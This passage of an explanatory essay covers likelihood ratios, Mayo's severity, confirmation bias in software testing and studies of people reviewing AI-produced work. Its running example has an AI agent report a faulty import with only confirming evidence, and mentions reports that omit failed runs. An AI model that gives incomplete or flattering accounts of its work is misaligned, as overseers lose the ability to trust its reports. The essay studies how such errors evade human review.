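P(C | pass) / P(not C | pass) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(pass | C) / P(pass | not C)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In words, the odds after the check are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

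The starting odds matter as much as the check. If agents got this repair right only one time in five, the odds would start at 1 to 4. A pass on the better test would then raise them to 4.75 to 4, which is again a probability of only 54 per cent. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a medical test errs 5 per cent of the time on both sick and healthy people, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19, yet a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill.

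A pass and a failure on the same test can also change confidence by very different amounts. On the test with a duplicate, a pass raises confidence by about four points and a failure lowers it by 30. People tend to miss such differences. McKenzie describes a study by Louisa Slowiaczek and colleagues in which participants judged whether an invented creature was a "Glom" or a "Fizo". With figures like theirs, the two kinds are equally common, and 10 per cent of Gloms and 50 per cent of Fizos wear hula hoops. Confidence that a creature is a Glom should rise to 64 per cent if it has no hula hoop and fall to 17 per cent if it has one. Participants answered 62 and 27 per cent. They were about right when the evidence favoured a Glom but lowered their confidence too little when it didn't, so on balance they believed too strongly in the hypothesis they were testing.

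### Confirming and falsifying with the same test

The new order is a better test than the duplicate, whether a person wants to confirm the agent's claim or falsify it. Because few wrong imports pass it, the new order is more likely to catch one, and a pass is stronger evidence for the claim. Someone who wants the best evidence for a claim should therefore choose the test most likely to expose it if it is wrong.

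*Hypothesis testing as risk behaviour with regard to beliefs* (Poletiek and Berndsen, 2000) examines this overlap between confirming and falsifying by comparing a tester to a gambler who weighs the chance of winning a bet against the prize. If the tester starts out 50 per cent confident, the test with a duplicate has an 87.5 per cent chance of raising confidence by four percentage points. The test with a new order has a 57.5 per cent chance of raising it by 33. Poletiek and Berndsen note that someone trying to confirm a claim could maximise either the chance of a favourable result or its value. Only someone who maximises the chance will prefer easy tests.

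In 1963, Popper proposed a measure of a test's severity that relies on probabilities rather than on logic alone, as Poletiek (2009) recounts in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*. Poletiek thinks this measure captures how people intuitively judge tests in everyday life.

No test should raise a checker's confidence on average. In the example, the owner's confidence after the test with a duplicate will be 54 per cent with probability 0.875 and 20 per cent with probability 0.125, which averages 50 per cent. The other test also averages 50 per cent, but confidence rises more after a pass and falls more after a failure. A checker who expects a test to raise her confidence should either be more confident already or expect to misread some results.

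The overlap applies only to the choice of test. After a failure, a person who hoped for a pass may still blame the test or rerun it until it passes.

### Asking about only one hypothesis

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, but people often look for only one of these probabilities. Treating that one as informative without finding out the other is an error that Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) call pseudodiagnosticity. They review research on it in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*.

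In a 1982 experiment by Kern and Doherty, 65 advanced medical students had to diagnose a patient who had a fever and a rash. The patient had one of two invented diseases, A or B, which were equally common. The students saw that the probability of a rash with disease A was 84 per cent, and could uncover one more figure. They needed the probability of a rash with disease B, because if that was also 84 per cent, the rash would be no evidence of which disease the patient had. Each student did two such problems. Only 11 chose the right figure both times, and about seven would have done so by choosing at random.

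The students may have assumed that the two percentages must add up to 100, so that 84 per cent for A implied 16 per cent for B. Doherty and colleagues tested this by telling 155 other students that the figures could add up to anything. Only 45 chose the figure that would complete the ratio, while 69 asked for more information about the hypothesis they already had information on. The success rate was higher than in most of the group's studies, so the mistaken assumption may explain part of the error, but most participants still failed to choose the figure they needed.

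Another of their experiments resembles writing a report on finished work. The researchers told 62 students that a creature was a Glom and gave them the percentages of Gloms and Fizos that had each of four features. The students then chose four of the eight percentages to convince a sceptical colleague. To make a good case, they needed to give both percentages for the same feature, but 32 of them chose no matching pair. Together, the students picked 172 figures about Gloms and 76 about Fizos. They already knew the answer and could see all the numbers, so neither uncertainty nor missing information can explain their choices.

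People do much better when they are shown the comparison. In an experiment by Skov and Sherman, participants chose which features to ask a creature about. They saw the percentages for both kinds of creature together, and they strongly preferred the most informative questions. Trope and Mackie had participants write their own questions, which were informative only when the researchers named an alternative hypothesis. In a 1981 study, people learned to choose the right figures only if they had reached a wrong conclusion, been told it was wrong and then seen a matching pair.

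In the shop example, a correct import would drop the three duplicates, but so would a faulty one that matched rows by customer alone. The agent's report therefore gives only half of a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the result is if the import is correct. It leaves out how likely the same result is if the import is wrong.

### Severity

In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. The severity with which a claim has passed is the probability that the test would have found it false if it were. She assesses how thoroughly a test has probed a claim and does not try to calculate the probability that the claim is true.

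Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set two conditions for a severe test. The result must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. For a check that simply passes or fails, the severity of a pass is the share of wrong work that would have failed. In the shop, that share is 20 per cent for the test with a duplicate and 80 per cent for the test with a new order. A check that failed 80 per cent of all work at random would meet the second condition. It would not meet the first as Mayo and Spanos later explained it, because they count a result as agreeing with a claim only if the claim makes that result more probable.

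Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test. Van Dongen and colleagues take an example from Mayo in which engineers measure the temperature of water leaking from a plant. The average of 100 readings is 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. If the true temperature were 150, the average would have been below 152 more than 97 per cent of the time, so the claim "above 150" has passed a severe test. If the true temperature were 153, an average of 152 or less would occur only 16 per cent of the time, so the severity for "above 153" is 16 per cent. The readings are therefore much better evidence for the first claim than for the second, which is stronger. Similarly, the agent's demonstration is better evidence for "the import drops duplicates" than for "the import drops duplicates and nothing else".

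Unlike their probabilities, the severities of a claim and its denial can both be very low, as Mayo notes in her blog post *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013). If nobody has run the import, neither "it works" nor "it doesn't work" has passed any test, but a Bayesian must still assign them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

Critics of Mayo have used the medical test to argue that severity can mislead. A healthy person would test negative 95 per cent of the time, so when a patient tests positive, the claim that they are ill seems to have passed a severe test, even though it is probably false. Colin Howson concluded that Mayo's reasoning was unsound. Dethier rejects this, because statisticians in Mayo's tradition would use the known rate of the disease when the patient is a random member of the population. Peter Achinstein objects that people want good reason to believe a hypothesis,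 and that passing a severe test does not by itself provide it. Dethier thinks Achinstein largely fails to defend this objection, but doubts that Mayo's arguments will persuade anyone who does not already share her outlook. A company with records of a thousand similar repairs by the same agent should use the error rate from those records. A shop owner with one import and no records can only guess at the starting probability, but can still ask whether a wrong import would have failed the test.

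Mayo and the Bayesians also disagree about whether the way a checker gathered the evidence matters once the results are in. Many Bayesians consider only how probable the actual results are under each hypothesis, while Mayo also considers what else the procedure could have produced. In the earlier example, a checker runs a test up to three times and stops at the first pass, which raises the chance that wrong work gets through from 20 to about 49 per cent. Suppose that right work passes a single run 95 per cent of the time, and that the work's owner starts out 50 per cent confident that it is right. If the checker reports only "it passed", an owner who assumes a single run will become 83 per cent confident, when the right figure is 67. If the checker reports two failures followed by a pass, a Bayesian owner's confidence will fall below 2 per cent, whatever the stopping rule was. Mayo would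 still want to know the rule. For someone reading a report on finished work, the greater danger is that it omits the failed runs, which on either account makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Explanations that people invent after a failure raise a related problem. A programmer may say that the network must have dropped out at exactly the wrong moment, which would make the failure certain. Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. This hypothesis will have a higher likelihood than almost any explanation proposed in advance. A Bayesian can reply that such an explanation deserves a very low starting probability, but a checker who looks only at the likelihood ratio will overlook that starting probability.

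Comparing a claim with a single rival can also be misleading. Mayo discusses an example from van Dongen and colleagues in which one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives unlimited support to "90 per cent of swans are white" over that rival. But seeing one white swan hardly tests whether the figure is 90 per cent rather than 30. The shop calculation has the same weakness, because it allowed only two kinds of fault and so would give an import that passed both tests a 100 per cent chance of being right. The import that misses duplicates with a space after the order number would also pass both if the owner happened to use an ordinary duplicate.

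Van Dongen and colleagues argue that no one can say whether a test is good at finding flaws without saying which flaws. They would compare a claim with its most plausible rivals. Mayo wants the rivals to cover every possibility within a statistical model. That is easy when the only unknown is the proportion of white swans, but no one can list everything that might be wrong with a program, so a checker has little choice but to name particular faults and ask how severe the test is for each. This is close to Mayo's own advice to break a large question into local ones that a tester can probe severely.

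### What makes a test disconfirming

Popper's advice to look for failures calls for disconfirming tests, which are tests that wrong work would probably fail. Right work should usually pass them, or a failure would mean little. They can be positive or negative, and negative tests alone cannot show that a claim covers too much. Which tests are disconfirming depends on how the work is likely to be wrong. When most wrong imports drop too much, the returning customer's new order is a disconfirming test and the duplicate is not. If most dropped nothing, only the duplicate would be disconfirming. A new customer's first order is a negative test, but it is not disconfirming in either case because all these imports would keep it.

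## How people choose tests for software

Unlike Wason's students, software testers usually have a specification, a written description of what the program should do, so they don't have to guess the rule. But the specification also suggests which cases to try, and experiments going back to the 1990s have found that testers mostly try those. Their tests will therefore tend to miss faults in behaviour the specification leaves out.

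### Testing what the specification describes

Researchers first identified the positive test strategy in abstract puzzles. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments that looked for it in more practical work. People with varying expertise did functional testing, which means judging a program by what it does without reading its code. They tended to test only the functions that the specification described. More expert testers and those with a fuller specification did this somewhat less, but they still did it. The most advanced testers in this research group's experiments were senior and graduate students of computer science, so "expertise" here does not mean years in a testing job.

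In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. The briefest specifications only sketched the program's features, the middle ones described what it should do with valid input, and the fullest also covered invalid input. Testers favoured positive tests in every condition. In some cases the imbalance was larger when the program contained errors, although one might expect a tester who finds an error to look for others. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their remarks supported the idea that they took their hypotheses from the specification.

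In *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues review their own work and report about four positive tests, designed to show that "the program works", for every test that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still showed the bias.

Working testers give similar figures for their own tests. In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners, most with at least five years of testing experience, what percentage of their tests were negative. Twenty-three answered between 5 and 25 per cent, a range that includes the 20 per cent implied by a ratio of four positive tests to one negative. Seventeen answered more than 25 per cent, 12 answered less than 5, and eight did not know. The respondents gave estimates and may never have counted their tests,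 and they may not all have meant the same thing by "negative".

### Different meanings of a negative test

The researchers do not agree on the term either. Leventhal and colleagues sorted possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and counted a test as positive if its input was valid and negative if it was invalid. Iflaah Salman, who has run experiments on testers, counts a test as consistent if it checks something the specification explicitly covers and inconsistent if it checks something the specification leaves out. Suppose a specification requires a phone-number field to reject letters. A test that enters letters in the field is negative by the first definition, because letters are invalid input, but consistent by Salman's, because the specification covers them.

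Klayman and Ha's distinction depends instead on what the claim predicts. Suppose the shop's specification requires the import to drop any row with the same customer and order number as an earlier row, keep every other row, and mark a row for review if it has no order number. The table classifies four tests of the claim that the import drops duplicate orders and nothing else.

| Test | Klayman and Ha | Leventhal and colleagues | Salman |
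|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate | Positive | Positive | Consistent |
| A returning customer's new order | Negative | Positive | Consistent |
| A row with no order number | Negative | Negative | Consistent |
| A duplicate with a space after its order number | Positive | Depends on whether the space is valid | Inconsistent |

The returning customer's new order exposes the agent's faulty import, yet it would count towards the tester's bias under both measures from software research. The duplicate with a space exposes the other faulty import from the earlier example. It is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, but Salman would credit the tester with looking beyond the specification. Neither kind of count therefore measures how likely the tests were to reveal a fault.

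How bias is measured also affects how much a fuller specification seems to help. If the specification starts to cover invalid input, a tester who follows it will try some invalid input, and Leventhal and colleagues' count will show less bias. Salman's count will show no improvement, because the new tests are consistent with the specification. The testers in the 1990s experiments may just have followed a longer specification. Their testing did improve, which is a good reason to write fuller specifications, but the improvement doesn't show that they had become more willing to challenge the program. Because the two measures count different things, nobody can directly compare the four-to-one ratio with a ratio of consistent to inconsistent tests.

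Inconsistent tests are also harder because the tester needs another oracle. If the specification doesn't cover spaces after an order number, she must ask the owner or decide what the import should do. An odd result may then show a gap in the specification rather than a fault in the program. This extra work may partly explain why people write few such tests.

### The MusicFone experiment

Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, describes an experiment with 42 master's students on a testing course at the University of Oulu in Finland. More than 80 per cent had less than six months' experience of testing. They designed tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. They worked from a requirements document and a screenshot, and wrote their tests on paper without running them. In every lecture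 before the experiment, their teachers had encouraged them to think up tests of things a specification leaves out.

The researchers drew up a list of possible tests, 18 of them consistent and 50 inconsistent. If a student wrote c consistent tests and i inconsistent ones, the student's score was

z = c/18 − i/50

All 42 students scored above zero, which means that each covered a larger share of the consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones.

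This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the score depends on how long the researchers' lists are. A student who wrote nine tests of each kind would score 9/18 − 9/50, or 0.32, and count as biased. To score zero with nine consistent tests, the student would need 25 inconsistent ones. The list of inconsistent tests can never be complete, because no one can list everything a specification leaves out. The researchers began with 37 and added 13 that the students had thought of. Adding more would raise the score of every student who had written any inconsistent tests, even though the students' work would be the same.

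The raw counts are better evidence. The students wrote 371 usable tests, or about nine each. Significantly more were consistent than inconsistent, and the difference was large by the usual statistical standards. Some students wrote no inconsistent tests, even after the encouragement in the lectures. Classifying the tests required judgement. When two researchers separately classified 108 of them, their agreement was 66 per cent on a scale that corrects for chance, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

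Because nobody ran the tests, the experiment cannot show how many faults the students would have missed. It also cannot show whether they were unwilling to challenge the program or were simply unsure how it worked. MusicFone was complicated and unfamiliar, and the researchers suggest that students were still working out what it did while they designed their tests. Students in that position might well start with the document in front of them.

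### Time pressure

The MusicFone experiment also tested whether time pressure makes the imbalance worse. Half of the students had 30 minutes and heard repeated reminders of the time, while the others had 60 minutes and no reminders. In a trial run, five other students had needed 45 minutes on average. The 30-minute group felt more time pressure, with a median rating of 83 out of 100, compared with 55 in the other group.

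Time pressure had no significant effect on which tests the students chose. The hurried group wrote 174 usable tests, and the group with twice as much time wrote 197. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 were consistent and two were inconsistent, so the second group used its extra time almost entirely to test more of what the specification covered. Its average z was slightly higher than the hurried group's, although the researchers had predicted it would be lower.

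Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 working testers and identified 20 influences on whether they confirm the specified behaviour or look beyond it. Time and experience were the two major themes. Time pressure made testers more likely to confirm the specified behaviour and strengthened other influences in that direction. Experience made them more likely to look beyond it, as did some working practices, such as having other project members review the tests.

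Later experiments support the interviews. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined the Oulu experiment with three repetitions and found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias. Results differed from site to site, and the researchers could not trace the differences to any site feature they examined.

The first experiment may have been too small. With 21 people in each group, a test of the kind Salman used would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about half the time. The hurried students also had little room to get worse, since even those with an hour wrote few inconsistent tests. The combined analysis deserves more weight because it includes the first experiment's data and adds three more experiments. But the results varied between sites, so hurry may not have the same effect everywhere.

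There may also be a real difference between the students' task and a tester's job. Suppose a tester plans 12 tests of specified behaviour followed by eight of other cases, but has time to run only 14. She will run the first 12 and two of the rest, so the ratio of specified to other cases rises from 1.5:1 to 6:1. Time pressure has made her testing more one-sided without changing her plan or her beliefs. Most of the MusicFone students, by contrast, were still far from covering the specification when they stopped. If they were working through it in order, extra time would only have taken them further through it. This is conjecture, but it would explain why more time did not make their tests more varied. It also fits the interviews, in which testers' experience affected whether they began by confirming or by looking for problems.

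A hurried tester may not notice that anything is missing. In another of Salman's experiments, time pressure did not change how well the 87 novices thought they had performed.

### Experience and reasoning skill

In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) measured bias using versions of Wason's two puzzles, the three numbers and the four cards, rather than by examining participants' software tests. The 88 participants came from a large telecommunications company, three smaller software companies and a graduate course in computer engineering. Neither experience nor company size made a difference to their bias. People with stronger logical reasoning and a better strategy for testing hypotheses showed less bias.

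This seems to contradict the interviews, in which experience made testers look further, and the 1990s experiments, in which expertise helped a little. But much of what testers learn at work doesn't help with a puzzle. Someone who has seen several imports fail on stray spaces will try a stray space in the next one, but may still announce "going up by two" as the puzzle's rule after three triples.

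Enoiu and colleagues tried using a puzzle to train people against confirmation bias. All 12 participants heard a presentation about bias, and some also practised on a version of Wason's number game adapted to software. Everyone then tried to work out how an instructor turned a roll of five dice into a number. The rule was to count the dots around a central dot, so dice marked with numerals counted as zero. The researchers saw confirmation bias among the participants and a tendency for groups to settle on a shared idea. The experiment was too small to establish whether the practice helped.

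Knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it. In the survey by Enoiu and colleagues, 87 per cent of practitioners thought prior beliefs were a cause for concern in testing, and 70 per cent accepted that these beliefs influenced their own judgement. Even so, they noticed bias more readily in other people. Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, point to a lack of strategies for reducing the bias.

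### Do biased developers produce more defects?

If confirmation bias makes testing worse, developers with more of it should leave more faults in their code. Calikli and colleagues studied developers on one project at a telecommunications company and found that those with more bias tended to write more defect-prone code.

Calikli and Bener (2013), in *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, extended the work to five datasets from two Turkish companies, four of them from one telecommunications firm. They used developers' results on the two Wason puzzles to predict which parts of a program contained defects. Predictions from these results alone were about as good as predictions from code structure alone or from how much the code had changed, even though the puzzles have nothing to do with the programs.

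The result shows that the scores help predict where defects will be, but it doesn't show that bias caused the defects. Developers who reason well may make fewer mistakes when they write code, whatever tests they run afterwards. A company may also give its hardest modules to particular people. To connect bias to defects, researchers would need evidence beyond the puzzle scores that developers with high scores ran fewer tests that could expose faults, and that their code improved when they ran more.

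Summaries of the field sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of published research, cites two studies to conclude that confirmation bias in testing "increases production defects", meaning faults that reach users. That is plausible, but Calikli and Bener's data would look the same if weaker reasoning caused both the high scores and the faults.

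### How many tests should challenge the program?

The main objection to this research is that testers are supposed to show that the specified behaviour works, because customers rely on it every day. An import that cannot drop an ordinary duplicate is useless to the shop, however well it handles stray spaces. Specified behaviour can also fail, so checking it can find faults as well as reassure the owner. A tester who writes more consistent tests than inconsistent ones may therefore be doing the job properly.

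Salman accepts part of this objection. If a specification covered everything the program must and must not do, tests that followed it would be enough, and a high bias score would be harmless. But most specifications leave a great deal out, especially for large systems.

The best evidence that testers should write more negative tests is the number of defects those tests find. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic, Shukla and colleagues studied developers in industry who used test-driven development, which means writing a test before the code that must pass it. They counted a test as negative if it used the program in a way the requirements did not explicitly describe, which is close to what Salman calls "inconsistent". Only 29 per cent of the tests were negative, but they revealed 71 per cent of the defects the tests found. On average, a negative test revealed about six times as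 many defects as a positive one (71/29 divided by 29/71).

*Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development* describes an earlier academic experiment that compared developers who wrote tests first with developers who wrote them last. Among those who wrote tests first, negative tests again made up 29 per cent of the total but contributed 65 per cent of the overall score for test quality. *TDDHQ*, the research group's later proposal for improving test-driven development, mentions the same pattern in several of the group's studies.

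These averages are a good reason for a developer with few negative tests to write more, but they don't show when to stop. The first negative tests may catch the obvious omissions, leaving fewer defects for later ones to find. The averages also count every defect equally, although one fault in a function that everyone uses can do more harm than several in rare cases. Test-driven development may also make positive tests look less useful than they are, because a programmer who writes a test first will often use it to remove a fault before anyone counts the remaining defects.

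To find the best mix of tests, researchers would have to assign different mixes to comparable testers, give them equal time on programs with realistic faults, and weight the faults they found by the harm each would do. Causevic and colleagues counted defects, but the developers in their study chose their own mix. The MusicFone students also chose their own mix, and they did not run their tests.

Even a good experiment would not yield one ratio for all programs, because the right number of consistent tests depends on how much the specification covers. A tax program with 500 rules needs at least 500 tests of specified behaviour. A tester who added 125 tests of unspecified cases would have a ratio of four to one and might have done excellent work. The shop's import has three rules. A tester who wrote 12 tests of those rules and three other tests would have the same ratio, but several of the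 12 would probably repeat one another, and she could have used that time to try a stray space or a file that ends halfway through a row.

The effort each test takes also matters. Once someone has written a test of specified behaviour, a computer can repeat it after every change with almost no further effort. Salman and colleagues therefore suggest automating consistent tests and having people concentrate on inconsistent ones. A team that did this might have hundreds of consistent tests and only a few dozen inconsistent ones, even if its testers spent most of their day trying to break the program.

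## How people review work they know an AI produced

Suppose the shop owner asks a programmer to review the agent's repair. The programmer reads the report, imports one duplicate, sees it disappear and approves the change. Software testers mostly test what a specification describes, so her choice of test is unsurprising. Confirmation bias can lead to this false pass, but so can automation bias, if she trusts AI agents; anchoring, if she saw the agent's answer before forming her own; or lack of effort, if she wanted to finish quickly. More than one of these may affect the same reviewer.

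### Telling the explanations apart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code for security flaws, describes two kinds of error that follow from it, which are following wrong advice (errors of commission) and missing problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). Suppose an AI agent removes a returning customer's new order from a company's records because it mistakes the order for a duplicate. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she sees the deletion and accepts the agent's explanation. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at such orders because the agent didn't mention them.

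Automation bias is deferring to a claim because a machine made it. A reviewer who distrusts AI agents can have confirmation bias without automation bias, because confirmation bias depends on what the reviewer already believes.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes anchoring as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. For example, if a file contains 50 duplicates but an agent's log shows 200 dropped rows, a reviewer estimating the number of duplicates may settle on a figure closer to 200 than to 50, even if she doesn't particularly trust the agent.

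A reviewer who makes too little effort runs few tests of any kind, while one with confirmation bias may spend all afternoon repeating one kind of test, such as importing hundreds of duplicates.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same faulty import to several groups of reviewers and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What would support the explanation |
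|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Some reviewers hear that a colleague made the repair, not an agent | They approve it less often |
| Anchoring | Some reviewers estimate the number of duplicates before seeing the agent's figure | Their estimates are further from that figure |
| Lack of effort | Some reviewers get a tool that makes each test quicker to run | They run more tests of every kind and catch more faults |
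| Confirmation bias | Some reviewers hear that the repair works, others that it loses orders | The groups test different rows, or read the same result differently |

The changes overlap a little, because reviewers who have to estimate the number of duplicates themselves also work harder. The experimenter would therefore need to record how long reviewers spent and which tests they ran.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes close to isolating automation bias. Participants answered an identification task, then received advice from an AI system. The researchers counted automation bias when someone abandoned their own answer for incorrect advice. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US Military Academy. Anchoring on the AI's answer is an unlikely explanation, because participants had already given their own. The experiment measured only errors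 of commission.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of them correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences are large, but the study can't separate automation bias from anchoring because the radiologists thought all the suggestions came from AI. A colleague's wrong suggestion might have misled them just as much.

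Lack of effort may explain part of what researchers call automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that matched their work.

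An AI label can also make reviewers harsher. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical texts labeled as AI-generated.

### Fourteen developers at work

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professional developers work for an hour each on projects of their own choice. The participants used whichever language models they liked and talked aloud as they worked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, each a distinguishable step towards a single goal, such as reading code, editing it or asking a model a question.

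To identify biased actions, the researchers began with 239 named biases, kept 90 that could affect work with a language model, and sorted these into 15 categories with a psychologist's help. They then examined what each developer did and said, labelled each action with any categories that seemed to apply, and discussed the labels until they agreed. They counted an action as biased if it had at least one label.

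| | Actions | With at least one bias | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a language model | 808 | 456 | 56.4% |
| Other actions | 1,205 | 527 | 43.7% |
| All actions | 2,013 | 983 | 48.8% |

(The paper's abstract gives 56.4 per cent as the models' share of all biased actions, but by these counts that share is 456 of 983, or 46.4 per cent.)

The difference of nearly 13 percentage points does not show that using a model caused the bias. The developers chose when to use one, perhaps when a task was hard or they were in a hurry, and either could also have made them careless. The researchers expected AI assistance to amplify bias and could see which actions involved a model, so their labeling of the actions was open to confirmation bias. Their significance test also treated the actions as independent, although the same 14 people performed them all.

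Some of the categories, such as treating a tool as if it were human, apply more easily to a conversation with a model than to an ordinary edit. This can't explain most of the difference, because the researchers still found one when they coded the actions with a set of ten categories from before language models became common. Under those categories, 53.7 per cent of the actions involving a model showed bias, compared with 42.7 per cent of the others.

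It is less clear that the biased actions did harm. Developers later undid or discarded 29.8 per cent of the biased actions that involved a model, almost the same as the rate for all actions that involved one (29.5 per cent). However, many mistakes may take longer than an hour to come to light.

Confirmation bias was less common than some other problems. Of the 808 actions involving a model, Zhou and colleagues put 156 in "instant gratification", which covers taking a quick result despite later drawbacks, and 102 in the category that includes automation bias. They put 77 in the category that includes confirmation bias and 76 in the one that includes anchoring.

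The researchers' examples show how hard it is to tell confirmation bias from other causes by watching people work. One developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT, then dismissed its later, correct answer as wrong too. This looks like confirmation bias against the AI. Another pasted in styling code that broke his page, but he had not been sure it would work, so he can't have been protecting a firm belief that it was right. A third, who "did not want to deal with HTML", pasted code from one model and then another without reviewing it, until a version ran without errors. The researchers labelled this as undue preference for a machine's suggestions, but he may just have wanted to avoid the work.

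### Reading code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed only what reviewers believed about its origin. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, each about 77 lines long. People had written all the code before October 2021, but in two of each reviewer's files, a comment said that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had generated certain passages. The researchers rotated the labels so that the same passage was labelled for some reviewers and not for others.

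An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, on one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on very short ones. Many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their jumps did not change, which suggests that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely.

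Reviewers may have taken longer partly because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and not only because they were suspicious of AI. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. A human author's description of what the code should do might have had the same effect.

Twenty reviewers said they judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected few logical errors in the code labelled as AI-written and concentrated on its style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. One test manager, who trusted AI-written code more than human-written code, reported paying little attention to the labelled passages when short of time, but spent longer on the files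 that contained them.

In the shop, a reviewer who trusted the agent's logic might check the variable names and skip the comparison that ignores the order number. She would then be unlikely to discover that her trust was misplaced. Confirmation bias can affect the choice of tests in this way, but the evidence comes from interviews, and Khojah and colleagues found no consistent difference in eye movements between reviewers who changed their criteria and those who didn't. The researchers put faults in all four files but did not measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

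### How many errors reviewers catch

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well programmers detect incorrect assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it can automatically check whether code behaves correctly. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each with an assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. About half of the assertions were wrong.

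The programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, with average confidence of about four out of five in both cases. Since they approved the other 51.0 per cent of incorrect assertions, they were only 1.45 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one (73.9/51.0). If half of the assertions were correct, an approved one had a 59 per cent chance of being correct.

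Programmers' accuracy in judging correct and incorrect assertions differed most for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return a single 1, but the faulty assertion had it returning two 1s. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion recognised the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one approved it. Neither of the two examples in the function's description has a repeated number in its first list, so a programmer who tried them would have seen the faulty assertion pass both times.

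Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. The first group may have found the error because they put in more effort, or they may have taken longer because they had already noticed something odd.

How often people catch errors in work they believe an AI produced depends on the kind of error. Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for choosing a figure, although the rules were on the screen. One figure was right for a technical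 reason, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. Too much trust in the AI would explain why workers missed errors but not why they rejected a correct figure, so lack of understanding was probably part of the problem.

Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, which suggests that they were avoiding work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small and hard to win. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, so first impressions of the AI had little lasting effect.

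Workers sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as an example of automation bias. The link with workers' attitudes is better evidence for that bias than the effect of extra work is. But the researchers measured attitudes without changing them, and they showed nobody the same figures attributed to a person.

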